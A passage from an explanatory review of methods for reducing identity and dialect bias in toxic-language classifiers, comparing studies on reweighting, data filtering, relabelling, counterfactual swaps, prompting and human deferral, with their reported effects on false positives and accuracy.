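Every correction in the two tables above lowered the AUC on the original test. Part of the loss may come from removing the bias itself, because the test tweets came from the same searches as the training tweets. In the invented example, a classifier that used only whether a post has the identity term or the neutral word would have an AUC of 0.68 on the retrieved posts with either word, since the identity term is in 60 of the 70 abusive posts but in only half of the 100 harmless ones. On the platform, where both words are equally common in abuse, its AUC would be 0.50, the same as guessing. A classifier that stopped using the term would therefore do worse on the retrieved posts without doing any worse on the platform.

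A correction that damages the classifier would also lower this score. To tell such damage from a reduction in bias, a team needs labelled posts that the query did not select. Neither Park and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested on a random sample of tweets.

A low FPED can also mislead. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a classifier that gives every text the same label has an FPED of zero and is useless. This may partly explain why their FPED on the sexism data fell from 0.147 to 0.049 when they switched to debiased embeddings without any other correction, although Park and colleagues had found no benefit. The AUC on the templates also fell, from 0.673 to 0.624, so the classifier had moved closer to guessing.

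Errors that fall evenly on all groups do not raise the FPED either. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the language model MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 test cases that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still counted the quoted words against the text. These errors were spread evenly across the groups, so balancing identity terms would not help people who argue against hate.

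### What lists of identity terms leave out

Weighting and swapping both start from a list of identity terms. A list of gendered words does not include "football", so neither method would directly correct the classifier that flagged 70% of tweets about sport. A team can rank the vocabulary by PMI to look for such words, as Wiegand and colleagues did, but someone still has to judge which associations are wrong. Dialect is harder to capture in a list, because AAE differs from other English in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary.

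*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested methods that might deal with both. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on Founta and colleagues' tweets, combining the abusive and hateful classes. In debiased training, they trained RoBERTa alongside a simple classifier that received only a known source of bias, such as the dialect model's estimate. RoBERTa then gained little from learning what the simple classifier already predicted, and they discarded the simple classifier before use. In data filtering, which needs no list, they kept only a third of the training tweets, for example those on which the model was least confident of the correct label.

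They measured false positives on the test tweets and also counted how often each version flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training | Harmless tweets with neutral identity terms flagged | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white participants flagged | Tweets by African American participants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10.2% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased for dialect | – | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
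| Random third | 9.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Some AAE tweets relabelled | – | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Training on the hardest third of the examples reduced false positives for identity terms and AAE without lowering accuracy. It hardly changed the gap between African American and white participants, which went from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Debiased training that targeted dialect had little effect. A version that targeted swear words reduced false positives on harmless tweets containing them from 65% to 44%, but lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7% and raised false positives on neutral identity terms from 10% to 14%.

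The last row of the table comes from changing labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite each AAE tweet labelled toxic in the English associated with white Americans. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, reduced the gap between the two groups of participants to 3.7 points, and lowered F1 by 0.7 points. The lower F1 may not mean the classifier got worse, because the test labels have the same dialect bias.

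The researchers conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. Their evidence supports this for dialect, but the relabelling was crude. GPT-3 sometimes removed a swear word while rewriting a tweet, and a classifier trained on the original labels could determine whether the result counted as harmless. When three of the researchers checked 50 changed labels, they agreed with 84% of them on average. The researchers advise against using this relabelling method in practice and recommend that AAE speakers label such tweets.

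Zhou and colleagues also tried the methods on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected with Hatebase, 83% of which are toxic under the combined labels. Debiased training raised the false positive rate from 25.0% to 28.6% for neutral identity terms and from 63.6% to 72.7% for swear words. Each increase would fit one extra error, among 28 harmless tweets with identity terms and 11 with swear words. A team can hardly measure a correction, let alone make one, when its search returns so few harmless tweets with these words.

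### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have not found a correction that works on every measure. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested six corrections, including balanced sampling and swapping group terms, on BERT with the Civil Comments data. When they exchanged terms for Black and white people in a comment, the probability of the predicted label changed by an average of 3.2 percentage points without a correction and 0.5 points after training with swapped comments. But with this training, the gap in false positive rates between real comments about the two groups grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points. Both can happen because real comments about Black and white people also differ in their other words, which a swap leaves unchanged.

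They also tested prompts with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. An instruction to be fair reduced the model's false positive disparity between religions from 21.1 to 4.7 points and raised its accuracy on those comments from 77.5% to 80.5%. The instruction requires no training data, but the uncorrected BERT was more accurate, at 85.9%.

Weighting can also give a few harmless comments very high toxicity scores, even as the average score for such comments falls. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 Civil Comments, giving more weight to rare combinations of group and label. With weighting, a toxic comment that mentioned no group outscored a harmless one about gay or lesbian people 92% of the time, up from 80%, while overall AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.926. The average toxicity score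 of the harmless comments about gay or lesbian people fell from 0.17 to 0.08. However, 4.3% of them now scored above 0.99, where none had before, so a platform that automatically removes posts above that score would now remove them. That is only about four comments, though Surana found the same pattern for comments about Muslims and white people.

Other corrections leave the model unchanged and alter how a platform uses its scores. Surana tried setting a separate threshold for each group, which barely helped, and then deferring uncertain comments to human reviewers. With ordinary training, deferring the least certain 30% of comments reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.4% to 0.75%. Deferring 20% nearly closed the gap in error rates between comments about Muslims and comments that mentioned no group. For comments about white people, the gap was still 11 points after deferring 30%, because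 the classifier mislabeled many of them with high confidence. Deferral also requires people to read the comments, and it stopped working when Surana had trained the model to focus on whichever group currently had the worst results.

For prompted language models, *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) proposes learning explicit exceptions to a moderation policy, each with conditions that limit its use. The method reduces false positives for particular groups without changing the model's weights, and moderators can read the exceptions. But a team that learned exceptions from keyword-collected posts would have few ordinary mentions of a group to base them on.
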